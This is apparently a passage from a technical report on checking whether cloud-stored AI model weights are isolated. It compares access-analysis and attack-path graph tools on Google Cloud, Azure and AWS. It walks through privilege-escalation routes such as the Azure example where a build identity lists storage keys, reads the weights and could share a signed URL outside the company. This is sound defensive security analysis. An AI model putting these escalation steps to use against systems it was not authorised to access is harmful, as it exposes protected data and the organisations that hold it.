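It can also return "Unknown" when the person running the check lacks permission to see a relevant policy. For a principal from another company, the PAB policies are in that company's organization, so the developer normally can't see them. An unknown PAB policy can only restrict access further, so the developer should assume that it allows the read. An unknown allow policy is more worrying because it could grant access.

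Policy Troubleshooter doesn't cover access control lists, according to Google Cloud's *MCP Reference*. Policy Analyzer has the same gap, which is the most important one for a storage bucket.

### Is there a formal proof for Google Cloud?

Google doesn't publish a formal definition of its access rules. *Model Checking Access Control Policies* (Gouglidis, Kagia and Hu, 2023) builds one from Google's public documentation and tests it with NuSMV, a model checker. The model has principals, roles, permissions and resources, and returns "grant" or "deny" for each request. A property specifies the required decision for a certain kind of request, and NuSMV checks whether the property holds in the model.

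The researchers applied the method to three examples from Google's documentation, including a bucket for uploads. Alice, a data-processing expert, can create and delete files there, while a group of three uploaders can only create them. Both grants are on the project, so the bucket inherits them. NuSMV confirmed that the uploaders can't delete files. A second check, that nobody except Alice can create files, failed because the uploaders can. This check has almost the same form as isolation. If "create" were replaced with "read" and Alice with `loader`, it would cover direct access to `model-weights`.

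Gouglidis and colleagues showed that Google's allow policies can be represented in a model checker, but their examples are very small. They represented inheritance by writing an extra rule for each resource below a grant, and they listed the group's members in the rules. A real organization would need a program to do both. Their definition includes conditions, but no example uses one. The model leaves out deny policies, PAB policies, access control lists and impersonation, so it can't detect the route from `build` through `loader`. They didn't compare the model's decisions with Google Cloud's.

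Google describes Policy Analyzer as a search for role bindings that match a query. Google doesn't appear to document a solver-based proof like Zelkova's on AWS. None is described in its release notes for policy tools from June 2022 to September 2026 or in Hemrajani's overview of new access features.

A search may be enough for most allow policies. Role bindings list principals individually or as a defined set, such as a group or domain, and they don't contain the text patterns that make AWS policies hard to analyze. A complete search of the relevant policies will find every unconditional grant. A solver would be more useful for conditions, because it could show that no outsider can meet a particular condition, whereas Policy Analyzer may only return `CONDITIONAL`.

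AWS has also published evidence that its model agrees with its real authorization engine, based on 1,500 test cases that Barnett and colleagues ran. Policy Analyzer's documentation includes no comparable test. A developer could run a small version with two test projects, much as outsiders can on AWS.

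## What can be established on Azure, which has no direct equivalent?

Microsoft doesn't appear to offer a tool that proves who can read a storage account, the Azure resource that holds files. Administrators instead use several lists, queries and risk reports, each of which misses some way of reading the files. They can get fairly close to a proof for direct access, but they first have to turn off access through the storage account's keys, which Azure allows by default.

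### Who is outside a subscription?

On Azure, the designated account is a subscription, which contains resources but not people. Users, groups and the identities of programs belong to a tenant, which Microsoft defines as a dedicated instance of its identity service, Microsoft Entra ID. A tenant usually represents one organization and can have many subscriptions, so the people who work in WEIGHTS belong to the same tenant as those who work in CORPORATE. The developer therefore has to list the members of D, the set of permitted readers, by name.

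Administrators grant access through role assignments, which Microsoft describes as joining a principal, a role and a scope. As on Google Cloud, a role is a set of permissions. Members of a group also get the group's assignments. Microsoft's *Quickstart* lists four levels of scope: management group, subscription, resource group and resource. An assignment at one level also applies to everything below it.

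In the Azure version of the example, WEIGHTS, TRAINING and CORPORATE are three subscriptions in one tenant. The weights are in the storage account `labweights` in WEIGHTS. `loader` is a managed identity, which lets a program sign in without a stored password. `loader` has the role Storage Blob Data Reader on `labweights` (a blob is a stored file). `build` is the managed identity of the build service in CORPORATE, and `engineer` can run code as `build`. D contains only `loader`.

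Outsiders can also come from another tenant. Azure Lighthouse, a service for companies that manage other companies' systems, lets an administrator delegate a subscription to a second tenant, whose users then have roles in that subscription.

### What the lists and queries leave out

The role assignment list on a storage account's access control page shows which principals have a role on the account, including roles inherited from parent scopes. With some licences, it also marks assignments as "eligible", meaning the user must activate the role before using it. A check for isolation should count eligible assignments as access.

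According to Microsoft's *List Azure role assignments using the Azure portal*, the portal's list of role assignments omits roles that a service provider holds through Lighthouse. The downloaded version also omits classic administrators, an older kind of administrator with the same powers as an Owner. The developer can choose to include lower-level assignments in the download, which matters because an administrator can grant a role on a single container (a folder-like division of a storage account).

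A second view, "Check access", covers one principal at one scope. It shows roles assigned at that scope or above it, along with any deny assignments, which block access. It doesn't show roles assigned below that scope. If the developer checked `engineer` against the whole WEIGHTS subscription, the view would miss a role granted only on `labweights`. Like Google's Policy Troubleshooter, it cannot establish that no outsider has access.

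Azure Resource Graph can query how resources are configured across many subscriptions at once. jainsourabh (2026), in *Leveraging Azure Resource Graph Queries for Azure Storage Configuration*, recommends it for finding storage accounts that have SFTP (a file transfer protocol) or the hierarchical namespace switched on. Both settings matter because SFTP has its own local users and the hierarchical namespace allows access control lists on directories and files. A configuration query can show that either feature is on, but not who can use it to gain access.

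Attack path analysis, part of Microsoft Defender for Cloud, searches a graph of the customer's cloud for ways an attacker could start outside the organization, for example at a vulnerable machine exposed to the internet, and reach something valuable. The algorithm is proprietary. Microsoft says the service tests whether an exposed machine is actually reachable from outside. Microsoft's *Identify and remediate attack paths* warns that the attack path page may be empty because the service focuses on external attackers.

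An empty list of paths in Defender is therefore poor evidence of isolation. `engineer` already works inside the organization, so a route from `engineer` to the weights has no external starting point. If the build server were exposed and had a known flaw, Defender might show a path from the internet through `build` to `labweights`. Fixing the flaw could make that path disappear without changing `build`'s permissions. Defender may also show incomplete paths to users with limited permissions.

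Azure's closest equivalent to a list of readers is Defender's analysis of effective permissions. An administrator selects a resource in a query tool called Cloud Security Explorer and asks which identities have access and at what level. Microsoft promises "a complete mapping of all your cloud entitlements", but doesn't define "effective" precisely or explain how the analysis handles identities that can obtain a storage key. The tool also requires a paid plan. It is a good place to start looking for readers, but Microsoft publishes nothing about it comparable to AWS's papers on Zelkova.

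### The retirement of Entra Permissions Management

Microsoft used to offer another product, Entra Permissions Management, which analyzed permissions on Azure, AWS and Google Cloud. Microsoft acquired the technology when it bought CloudKnox in 2021. In *Important change announcement*, Dadzie (2025) said that Microsoft would stop selling the product to new customers and retire it on October 1, 2025. A later update moved the retirement to November 1, and Dadzie's *11 days remaining* (2025) confirmed that date, although customers could still ask for an extension.

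Microsoft recommends a product from another company, Delinea, to customers who need the full set of features. Microsoft says it finds unused identities and excessive permissions, much as the old product did. Goldstein (2025), in *The Future of CIEM in Microsoft Defender for Cloud*, promised other customers that Defender's existing permission features would stay. Dadzie had said in April that Defender would keep one of these features, the Permissions Creep Index, which scores excessive permissions. But Microsoft began removing it in December, according to Devicebase's *Upcoming change to CIEM recommendation logic* (2025). The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) noted that Microsoft had stopped selling the old product without a direct replacement.

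The loss is probably small for isolation, because these products mostly look for unused permissions that administrators can remove. Defender now treats a role assignment as inactive after 90 days without use. But an outside account that can read the weights breaks isolation whether or not it uses that access, and a report on unused permissions would list the account only if the access had gone unused.

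### Account keys and signed URLs

Role assignments alone cannot prove isolation, because Azure also accepts requests that carry no identity. Each storage account has access keys, and when a program signs a request with one, Azure checks the signature but not who made it. Microsoft calls this "super-user" access, because the caller can read and change everything in the storage account. Role assignments, their conditions and access control lists have no effect on such a request.

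A key holder can also create a shared access signature (SAS), a signed URL that gives limited access for a set time. The account key signs two of Microsoft's three types, the account SAS and the service SAS, while Entra credentials secure the third, the user delegation SAS. Anyone who has the URL can use it, even without an account in the tenant. Other clouds have similar credentials.

We can include keys in the definition of isolation by treating a storage account's key K as another identity. Then read(K, o, c) is true for every object o in the storage account, and p → K is true for any principal p that can obtain the key, so isolation fails if any outsider can obtain it.

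Many principals can get a storage account's keys. Azure separates permission to manage a storage account from permission to read its data, and the roles Owner, Contributor and Storage Account Contributor include only the first. But all three include the action `Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/listKeys/action`, which returns the keys. According to Microsoft, the Reader and Data Access role also includes this action, and the Azure web portal uses the account key by default for anyone whose role allows it. A manager who opens a file in the portal may be reading it with the key without having chosen to use it.

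Microsoft considers this a matter for customers to configure. In 2023, Orca Security reported a way to abuse such permissions, and Microsoft replied in *Best practices regarding Azure Storage Keys, Azure Functions* that this was not a security issue. Microsoft recommended giving people narrower roles and watching the activity log, which records each request to list keys. The log can show that `build` has fetched a key, but not where the copy went.

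### A clean list of data readers

Suppose the build service has to set up the virtual machines in WEIGHTS that load the model, so an administrator gives `build` the role Virtual Machine Contributor on the whole WEIGHTS subscription. The role's name does not suggest access to stored files, and the role does not include permission to read blobs under the caller's own identity.

A security reviewer then lists everyone with a role that reads blobs: Storage Blob Data Reader, Storage Blob Data Contributor or Storage Blob Data Owner. The only result is `loader`, and the list is correct. But Virtual Machine Contributor also includes permission to list storage keys, so `engineer` can get the weights as follows:

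1. `engineer` edits a build script, which then runs as `build`.
2. The script asks Azure for the keys of `labweights`, and Azure returns them because the role on WEIGHTS covers every storage account in the subscription.
3. The script signs a request for the weights with a key, and Azure returns the files.

The script could also make a signed URL and send it to someone outside the company. The table lists what the reviewer would see in each view.

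| View | Result |
|---|---|
| List of roles that read blobs | `loader` |
| Full role assignment list | `loader`, and `build` as Virtual Machine Contributor |
| "Check access" for `engineer` on `labweights` | no roles |
| Resource Graph query on the key setting | `labweights` accepts keys |
| Attack path analysis | probably nothing, since `engineer` starts inside the organization |

The reviewer could find the problem by combining the second and fourth rows, but would have to know what Virtual Machine Contributor contains.

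If the developer used Lighthouse to give another company the Virtual Machine Contributor role on WEIGHTS, that company's staff could read the weights without appearing even in the portal's full role assignment list. Lighthouse doesn't support roles that read data under the user's own identity, but it does support Virtual Machine Contributor, which has access to storage keys. Microsoft gives this access as an example of how a service provider could get at data.

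### What changes when the keys stop working

An administrator can make a storage account reject its own keys by setting `AllowSharedKeyAccess` to false. This also disables every signed URL that depends on a key, including old, forgotten ones. In the example, `build` could still list the keys, but step 3 would fail. Microsoft's *Disable Shared Key authorization and enforce with Azure Policy* describes this as removing the highest-risk type of credential.

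The Shared Key setting has no value by default, and Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account* explains that Azure treats no value as permission to use the keys. Because only an explicit false blocks the keys, a script that looks for storage accounts where the setting is true would miss all those where nobody has set it.

Some ways of reading remain. Leaving aside deny assignments, which can only remove access, the rule for a blob before the change is roughly

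read = Key ∨ KeySAS ∨ UserSAS ∨ Anonymous ∨ LocalUser ∨ ACL ∨ (Role ∧ Condition)

Setting `AllowSharedKeyAccess` to false removes the first two terms. Anonymous reads still work if the administrator has allowed them. The local users that come with SFTP are a separate method in Microsoft's list of ways to authorize access, so the developer should switch off both. That leaves

read = UserSAS ∨ ACL ∨ (Role ∧ Condition)

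The ACL term applies only to storage accounts that use the hierarchical namespace. Azure checks role assignments first, and if they don't allow the request, it checks the access control lists. A principal with no role can therefore read a file if the lists give it read permission on the file and execute permission on each directory above it. This means an access control list can add a reader who doesn't appear in any role assignment, but it can't protect the weights from someone whose role already allows reading them.

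A user delegation SAS can still give someone outside the tenant access to data, because it is a URL that works for whoever has it. But only a principal with Entra credentials can create the URL, so an outsider has to get it from a permitted reader or someone who can act as one.

With the other routes closed, the role assignment list is much better evidence. If only `loader` has a role that allows reading blobs in `labweights`, counting assignments at every level from the management group down to the container, no other principal in the tenant can read the weights directly under its own identity. A similar conclusion holds for Lighthouse users, because Lighthouse doesn't support roles that allow reading data. Access by resources registered in the tenant, which Microsoft calls "trusted access", remains unresolved. The logs may show this access as key authorization even after an administrator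 has disabled the keys, so the developer should trace any such entry to the service that made the request.

Indirect access is still possible. Virtual Machine Contributor lets `build` manage the machines in WEIGHTS. If `build` can run code on a machine that uses `loader`, it can read the weights as `loader`. Owners can assign themselves a role that reads blobs. Anyone with the Storage Account Contributor role can set `AllowSharedKeyAccess` back to true, list the keys and read everything.

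Azure Policy, which enforces rules on how people configure resources, can block that last step. Microsoft provides a built-in rule against key access. In "Audit" mode, the rule only reports storage accounts that break it, but in "Deny" mode it stops people from turning the keys back on. It doesn't correct storage accounts that already accept keys, and a change of mode can take up to 30 minutes to take effect. Anyone who can edit the rule can remove it, so the developer has to include those administrators in the analysis.

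A read-only lock on the storage account is a weaker alternative. It prevents anyone from listing the keys, but a key copied before the lock still works.

### Roles with wildcards

A developer who searches all role definitions for `listKeys` to find everyone who can list keys can miss roles that contain wildcards. For example, a custom role with the permission `Microsoft.Stor*/action` would allow listing storage keys, even though the permission doesn't contain `listKeys`.

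Parisel (2025), in *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach*, wrote a program called Belshazaar that expands such patterns. Parisel worked out by experiment where Azure allows a wildcard, expressed the rules as a grammar, and used it to match patterns against Microsoft's catalog of 15,481 management actions. A role definition can also list exceptions, called `NotActions`. If L(A) is the set of actions that match pattern A, and n₁ to nₘ are the exceptions, the permissions that A really gives are

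P = L(A) \ (L(n₁) ∪ … ∪ L(nₘ))

where \ means "without". In one of the paper's examples, the pattern covers everything in `Microsoft.AAD`, the exceptions remove reading and deleting, and five actions remain.

The study also measured how broadly a wildcard can match. Action names form a tree, with `Microsoft` near the top, then a service such as `Storage`, then types of resource. The distance between two actions is the depth of the last point their names share. A pattern's "diameter" is the smallest distance between any two actions it matches, so a low number means a broad pattern. A diameter of 1 means the pattern reaches two different services. For example, `Microsoft.Stor*/action` matches actions in both `Microsoft.Storage` and `Microsoft.StorageSync`.

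For each action in the catalog, Parisel generated 40 patterns by replacing a random part of the name with a wildcard, and excluded very obvious ones such as `Microsoft.*`. A genetic algorithm then kept the half with the widest reach, varied them, and repeated this for ten generations. The search took about three and a half hours on a desktop computer. About half the resulting pairs of actions had a diameter of 1, nearly all the rest had 2, and fewer than 3% had 3 or more. The reported median of 0.98 is below the smallest diameter found only because Parisel interpolated between whole numbers.

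These figures show what a badly placed wildcard could do, but not how often real roles contain one, because the algorithm searched for the widest patterns it could find and the study examined no customer's roles. According to Parisel, custom roles can have a wildcard inside a word, as in `Micr*ft.AAD`, but Microsoft's built-in roles don't use wildcards that way. The catalog covers only management actions, so it includes listing keys but not reading blobs directly.

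The expansion method is more useful for checking isolation than the statistics are. A developer could expand every role that applies to `labweights` and search the results for `listKeys`. They would have to repeat this whenever Microsoft adds actions to the catalog, because an existing wildcard can then match more actions.

Expansion would still miss roles that lead to the keys through another role. For example, the definition of the built-in role Azure File Sync Administrator contains no action for listing keys, but Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for Storage* says that the role gives read and write access to all data in a storage account through the keys. This is apparently because its holder can assign certain roles to service principals (the identities of programs), and two of those roles can list keys.

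### What AzureHound collects

Following such steps by hand across a whole tenant takes a long time. AzureHound, a program from the security company SpecterOps, collects the data that BloodHound searches for access paths.

AzureHound reads from two interfaces. It uses Microsoft Graph to collect the tenant's users, groups, applications, service principals, devices and directory roles. It uses Azure Resource Manager to collect subscriptions, the management groups above them, virtual machines and other resources. SpecterOps says the Resource Manager data includes role assignments at every scope. For stored files, AzureHound collects storage accounts, their role assignments and their blob containers. In the example, this data is enough to record that `build` is a Virtual Machine Contributor on WEIGHTS.

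AzureHound also collects key vaults, where companies store passwords and other secrets, and the policies that control access to them. Microsoft advises customers to keep storage keys in a vault, and someone who can read the right secret there can get the key without permission to list storage keys. AzureHound can't collect a signed URL in an email or a script, because the URL isn't an Azure resource.

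Microsoft Graph and Resource Manager have separate permission systems, as SpecterOps' *Keeping a Short Leash* (2026) explains. AzureHound needs application permissions or a directory role for Microsoft Graph, and role assignments for Resource Manager. Azure denies access to resources by default, so if an administrator lets AzureHound read WEIGHTS but forgets CORPORATE, the data will lack CORPORATE's resources and role assignments. BloodHound could then miss the route from `engineer` to `build`.

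## How do graph tools find indirect routes to the weights?

BloodHound, which searches the data AzureHound collects, treats a cloud environment as a graph. Each principal or resource is a node, and an edge leads from one node to another when whoever controls the first can gain control of the second. An access path is a chain of edges, which a computer can find even when the steps lie in different accounts. Several tools now do this for AWS. They differ mostly in how they decide whether an edge exists, and each can find only routes made of the kinds of step it models.

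Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, give the 2019 data breach at Capital One as an example of an indirect route. In their account, the attacker exploited a virtual machine's role to assume a second role that could read the bank's storage, exposing more than 100 million customer records.

### Building the graph

A graph tool first has to collect the configuration of every account. On AWS, one command per account returns the users, groups and roles along with their policies. The tool has to make more calls for buckets, functions and virtual machines, often a separate set for each region. It needs permission only to read settings, and it can do the rest of the work offline.

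Graph tools represent every user and role as a node. Some include no other nodes, but a path can also pass through something that isn't an identity, such as a Lambda function. The function runs with the permissions of a role, so someone who can replace its code and get it to run can act as that role. If the function is a node, the graph can show this as two edges, one from the person to the function and one from the function to its role.

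Edges are harder, because many relationships between two nodes give an attacker nothing. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* defines the edges that matter as those whose starting node can take enough control of the ending node to use the edges leading out of it. This is the arrow p → q in the definition of isolation. Permission to read a file usually gives the reader data but no new identity, so it can only be the last step of a path.

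### Searching back from the bucket

The outsider at the start of a path could be anyone, so it is easier to start at the bucket and work backwards:

```
reached = all principals that can read model-weights
queue   = reached
while queue is not empty:
    remove the first principal q from queue
    for every edge p → q:
        if p is not in reached:
            add p to reached and to the end of queue
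            next[p] = q
report every principal in reached that is outside WEIGHTS
```

The `next` entries record the path to the bucket, so the tool can print the steps for each outsider. The tool processes the queue in order of arrival, which makes each path as short as possible. No principal enters the queue twice, so the search ends even when several roles can assume each other in a circle.

On the normal example, the search runs as follows.

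| Principal removed from the queue | Edge found | Added |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | `loader` can read `model-weights` | `loader` |
| `loader` | `build` can assume `loader` | `build` |
| `build` | `engineer` can run code as `build` | `engineer` |
| `engineer` | none | nothing |

The search reports `build` and `engineer`, and the path for `engineer` is

engineer → build → loader → model-weights

`engineer` edits a script, the build service runs it as `build`, the script assumes `loader`, and AWS then lets it read the weights.

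A check of direct access covers only the first row. It correctly finds that `loader` can read the bucket and that `build` and `engineer` can't. An external analyzer for WEIGHTS also covers the second row, but if the developer approves its finding on `loader`, the report doesn't show who can run code as `build`. At a large company that could be hundreds of people, and the graph search would list them.

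The starting set should also include anyone who can rewrite the bucket policy and so grant themselves access.

The search processes each edge only once, so it is practical even on a graph with millions of edges. Deciding which edges to draw takes much more work.

### How tools decide whether an edge exists

Suppose `loader`'s trust policy lets `build` assume the role, but an SCP on CORPORATE denies role assumption. AWS would refuse the request, so the graph should have no edge from `build` to `loader`. A tool that reads only the trust policy will still draw that edge.

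Cartography, an open-source project that collects data from more than 30 platforms, records relationships but doesn't check whether the permissions behind them take effect, according to SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026), which introduces a newer tool. Cartography is still useful for questions that span several platforms, and it can show which roles trust unfamiliar accounts. Cartography's *AWS Schema* describes a field that marks an account as foreign if it wasn't among those scanned, even if a role trusts it. The choice of accounts therefore matters, much as it does for the zone of trust in IAM Access Analyzer. If the developer scans all three example accounts, CORPORATE doesn't count as foreign. Prowler, a security scanner, searches Cartography's graph for escalation chains, as Prowler's *Attack Paths Queries* explains, so its results depend partly on what Cartography recorded.

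PMapper, from the security company NCC Group, simulates AWS's authorization decisions on the user's own machine. Steringer (2021) writes in *Tool Release* that the simulation handles all policy types, including SCPs and permissions boundaries. RCPs were introduced later, but a simulation that omits them can only overstate access. PMapper's output separates direct from indirect access. In tecRacer's *Map out your IAM with PMapper* (2021), a query for who can upload files to S3 returns one role that "IS authorized" and another that can upload them "THRU" a different role.

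The step from `build` to `loader` would still be a problem because it crosses between accounts, and PMapper's command line had no cross-account checks as of version 1.1.3, according to NCC Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A developer would have to write a program that calls PMapper's library functions for connecting the graphs of two accounts. Fennerr's *Principal Mapper* is a modified version that adds commands for finding external access.

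IAMGraph uses a solver-based tool, IAMSpy, to decide which principals can assume a role. IAMGraph first draws a `TRUSTS` edge from each role to every principal or account in the role's trust policy. IAMSpy then checks which of these principals also have permission under their own policies, and IAMGraph draws a `CAN_ASSUME` edge for each one that does. In Kallio's demonstration, a user in one account reaches an administrator role in a production account through three role assumptions.

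The developer doesn't have the identity-based policies of principals in other companies' accounts and so can't give them to the solver, which means a search along `CAN_ASSUME` edges can miss those principals. A separate query for `TRUSTS` edges that lead outside the dataset shows that the trust exists but not who can use it. Kallio warns that an incomplete download can stop IAMSpy from loading one of the company's own accounts, so the user should confirm that every account is in the graph. IAMGraph covers only role assumption, so it would find the edge from `build` to `loader` but not the one from `engineer` to `build`, and its graph doesn't include the bucket.

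Security Risk Advisors' *Pruning Garden Paths in AWS with Neph* (2025) describes a tool that leaves some decisions to an analyst. Neph, which is still an alpha release, draws a "lead" where a relationship needs a closer look, for example where a trust policy names a principal but has conditions that could keep it out. The analyst then runs a local simulation to test whether the request would succeed. This keeps the graph small enough to read, but anyone using it as evidence of isolation has to count each untested lead as an edge.

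### What AWSHound evaluates first

AWSHound, which SpecterOps released in August 2026, collects AWS data for BloodHound. Before drawing an edge that represents access, it combines the principal's identity-based policies with its permissions boundary, the SCPs and the RCPs, then applies the resource's own policy if that kind of resource has one. Barnett and colleagues combine nearly the same layers using Zelkova. However, AWSHound works through the principals and resources it has collected rather than using a solver to cover every possible request.

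SpecterOps gives the example of a deployment role whose identity-based policy lets it create Lambda functions and pass any role to them. That policy alone would let the role run its own code as an administrator through a new function. But the role also has a permissions boundary that allows creating functions and doesn't mention passing roles, so AWS would refuse the request even though neither policy contains a deny. AWSHound therefore draws no edge, while a tool that read only the identity-based policy would report an escalation.

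AWSHound has 156 kinds of edge, and path search follows only 36 of them. The others record facts that may be useful but aren't steps an attacker can take. For instance, path search ignores `AWS_Trusts`, which means that a role's trust policy names a principal. It does follow `AWS_CanAssumeRole`, which AWSHound draws only if the principal's own policies also allow it to assume the role.

Some edges stand for several actions. A principal that can create a role, attach a policy to it and assume it can make itself an administrator, even if the account has no powerful role to take over. AWSHound turns this combination into a single edge to the whole account, and the search can continue from there to anything inside. `dept2/Admin`, the role from Shevrin and Margalit's example that creates a new role and deletes the bucket policy, would probably get such an edge. If the graph had only one edge per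 permission, a person would have to notice that the permissions work together.

SpecterOps also sells a version of the same analysis to companies. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) says this version keeps false positives "to near zero" but gives no measurements. The claim is doubtful if the commercial version handles conditions the way AWSHound does.

### Conditions without an answer

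A policy may allow a request only from a certain network, or only after the caller signs in with a second factor. Nobody can evaluate such a condition before someone makes a request, so AWSHound treats it as unknown. The tool keeps an allow statement unless it can show that the condition fails, and it drops a deny statement unless it can show that the condition holds. Shevrin and Margalit use the same rule for conditions that their model checker doesn't recognize.

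This is the right choice for testing isolation because the mistakes it causes are false positives. If `loader`'s trust policy allowed `build` only from one office network, AWSHound would still draw the edge and attach the condition, so the developer could decide whether the network restriction is good enough.

Conditions can also depend on earlier steps. SpecterOps built a demonstration organization in which a user in a development account can reach the organization's management account. One role along the way requires the caller to supply a code called an external ID, which the attacker can read from a parameter store beforehand. Later steps require particular tags. BloodHound displays these requirements on the edges, but its path search follows an edge whether or not the attacker can meet them, so an analyst has to check. SpecterOps calls the resulting paths hypothetical.

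### Separate rules for buckets and keys

For S3, AWSHound follows AWS's usual rules for requests within one account and between accounts. Encryption keys work differently. AWSHound checks three things in order, and the first that matches decides:

1. The key policy allows or denies the request directly.
2. The key policy hands authority to the key's account, and an identity-based policy then allows or denies the request.
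3. A KMS grant, a separate permission attached to the key, allows the operation.

If AWSHound couldn't collect a key policy, it draws no edge, which can cause a false negative. This is the opposite of how it treats unknown conditions. AWSHound also handles keys only within one account, so if a key policy in WEIGHTS lets a role in TRAINING decrypt, the graph will have no edge for that permission.

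A role needs both the files and the key to read the weights, so an analyst might count it as a reader only if the graph has an edge for each. Because of this gap, every role in TRAINING and CORPORATE would then look harmless, including any that can read and decrypt the weights. It is safer to ignore the key edges and treat permission to read the bucket as access. The route through `loader` doesn't have this problem if the key is in WEIGHTS, because `loader` is in the same account.

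AWSHound doesn't collect S3 data by default because that usually takes the most resources. `model-weights` is then missing from the graph, and a search for paths to it finds nothing. A developer can catch this by checking that the graph shows `loader` as a reader. Even with S3 collection on, AWSHound records at most 1,000 objects per bucket, so the developer should search for access to the bucket rather than to a particular file. The bucket settings that SpecterOps lists don't include access points or S3 Access Grants, either of which can give someone access.

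Path search also doesn't follow the edges for decrypting with a key or reading a stored parameter, because they lead to data rather than to a new identity. If AWSHound treats bucket reads the same way, a search of even a correct graph would find no path to `model-weights`. The developer can avoid this by first listing the bucket's readers and then searching for paths to each of them, as the algorithm above does.

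### From `engineer` to `build`

AWSHound covers the step from `build` to `loader`, which is an ordinary role assumption. Whether it can find the step before that depends on the kind of build service the company uses.

| How `engineer` runs code as `build` | Edges in BloodHound |
|---|---|
| replaces the code of a Lambda function that runs as `build` | `AWS_CanUpdateLambdaCode`, then `AWS_RunsAs` |
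| sends a command to a virtual machine that runs as `build` | `AWS_SSMCanSendCommand`, then `AWS_RunsAs` |
| edits a GitHub repository whose automated jobs run as `build` | `GH_CanAssumeIdentity`, from separate GitHub data |
| edits a script that AWS CodeBuild runs as `build` | none yet |

AWSHound finds the first two routes. The third starts outside AWS. SpecterOps' *Repository can assume this cloud identity via OIDC federation* explains that anyone who can run a job in the repository can obtain a token that AWS accepts for the role. BloodHound needs data about GitHub to show this route, which then begins at the person's GitHub account, and `engineer` might have no permissions in AWS.

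SpecterOps plans to add support for CodeBuild, AWS's build service, to AWSHound. Until then, a company that uses CodeBuild could search for paths to the weights and find `build` but not `engineer`.

AWSHound has other gaps that matter for AI developers in particular. It doesn't collect data from SageMaker, AWS's service for training and hosting models, which runs jobs and notebooks under roles. It covers EKS, AWS's managed Kubernetes service, but like Google's Policy Analyzer it doesn't read the access rules inside a cluster. It also doesn't collect assignments from IAM Identity Center, which many companies use to sign their staff in to AWS. If `engineer` signs in that way, the graph includes the role that `engineer` receives but doesn't link it to the person.

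### A run on more than 500 accounts

SpecterOps reports running AWSHound on a real organization with more than 500 accounts. Processing took roughly 15 minutes, mostly to decide which edges to draw, and produced about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges. SpecterOps doesn't say whether S3 collection was on.

The run shows that it would be practical for a developer to rebuild the graph every day, but not how many of the 10.5 million edges were correct or how many edges were missing. SpecterOps asks users to report any path they don't believe, which should help it remove false edges over time. Users are much less likely to report missing edges, because they have no reason to question a path that isn't on the screen.

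The graph can also be missing a whole account. AWSHound scans an organization by assuming a role in each account. If it can't assume the role, it logs the failure and moves on. This is sensible for a scan of 500 accounts, but if AWSHound skipped CORPORATE, the graph wouldn't show the path from `engineer` to the weights. The developer should check the log for skipped accounts before trusting an empty result.

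### Amazon's graph with Zelkova

Amazon's internal tool Security Invariants combines a graph with Zelkova to check the company's own services before launch. Xu, Guo and colleagues describe it in *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*. A scanner records the state of every resource in a set of accounts, and each resource becomes a node. Where a relationship depends on a policy, the tool draws an edge only if Zelkova finds that the policy allows it. Another program, Apache Jena, then searches the graph for violations of Amazon's security rules.

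In the paper's example, role R1 can assume role R2, R2 can assume R3, and R3 can attach policies to R1. Someone with access to R1 can therefore assume R2, then R3, attach an administrator policy to R1, and gain full control. A reviewer who looked only at R1's policies would see just the permission to assume R2.

With Zelkova, a complicated text pattern or condition is less likely to produce a wrong edge. But Xu and colleagues' example questions concern single policies, such as whether a policy allows access from a given resource. Role assumption needs two policies to agree, and the paper doesn't explain how the tool combines them. Barnett and colleagues later showed that this step is easy to get wrong.

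To test the speed, the researchers sampled 690 scans from a 24-hour period. Scan time was roughly proportional to the number of resources, except for eight scans that took 2.5 to 4 times longer than similar ones. The largest scan they describe in detail covered 72 accounts and 646,631 resources and took about four and a half hours. Another scan, with fewer resources, took more than twelve hours. By running scans in parallel, Amazon can analyze over 600 million resources a day.

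The teams that built the services marked 7.0% of the findings as not useful. In most of these cases (5.2% of all findings), some other control already dealt with the risk, and another 1.7% concerned test resources. Only 0.1% of findings were wrong. That figure covers all of the tool's checks, including simple ones such as whether a bucket keeps logs, so the false positive rate for chains of roles alone could be higher. The researchers also didn't measure how many risks the tool missed, which matters more for model weights.

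### The list of possible steps

All of these tools work from a list of the ways one identity can gain the use of another. If a way isn't on the list, the tool draws no edge for it and misses every path that depends on that edge, without giving a warning. Good policy evaluation doesn't help, because the tool never evaluates the missing step. Long paths are especially easy to miss, since one unlisted step is enough to hide them.

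Hu and Khurshid tried to list every AWS operation that can pass permissions from one entity to another. They reviewed the documentation of more than 14,000 operations by hand and grouped the ones they found into 219 templates. Each template gives a type of source, a type of recipient and the operations that connect them.

| Kind of step | Example | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| permission request | attach a policy to oneself | 15 |
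| permission delegation | update a CloudFormation stack (a set of resources AWS manages together) so that it changes a function's role | 149 |
| permission inheritance | add a user to a group | 6 |
| code execution | replace a function's code | 42 |
| credential takeover | create an access key for another user | 7 |

About two thirds of the templates involve delegation, in which an attacker gets a service to change permissions on their behalf. Hu and Khurshid found the worst coverage here. Neither PMapper nor Shevrin and Margalit's model checker had delegation steps, and none of the four earlier tools they reviewed fully covered even one of the five kinds. Hu and Khurshid also say that PMapper has no code execution steps, which may understate its coverage. Fennerr's copy of the PMapper documentation describes a user who can't read a file but can start a virtual machine that can, which looks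 like code execution. Gaps in a tool's list of steps also don't show how often it misses a real route, which has to be tested separately.

The number of templates isn't directly comparable with AWSHound's 36 searchable edges, because one edge can cover several operations and one template can apply to many situations. Any such list also goes out of date as AWS adds services. Datadog's *Introducing pathfinding.cloud* describes a public catalog of known escalation techniques. Graph tool developers can use it to look for omissions, but it won't include techniques that nobody has published.

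Hu and Khurshid's tool, TAC, also searches differently. It lets permissions spread from each entity to those that can use it. If A(q) is the set of permissions that q holds, each round replaces it with

A′(q) = A(q) ∪ ⋃ A(p)

where the union covers every p whose permissions currently pass to q. The rounds continue until no set grows. TAC then considers which actions the attacker's new permissions allow, changes the graph to reflect one of them, and spreads the permissions again. In the example, permission to read the weights passes from `loader` to `build` once `build` assumes the role, and from `build` to `engineer` once `engineer` runs code there.

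Updating the graph during the search helps find attacks that change policies along the way. AWSHound evaluates policies as they were when it collected them, so it finds such an attack only when one of its combined edges covers the whole sequence. Shevrin and Margalit's model checker can find new sequences of the actions it knows, but it takes longer. With 80 accounts and no fixed starting point for the attacker, it took about six and a half minutes to find a two-step path.

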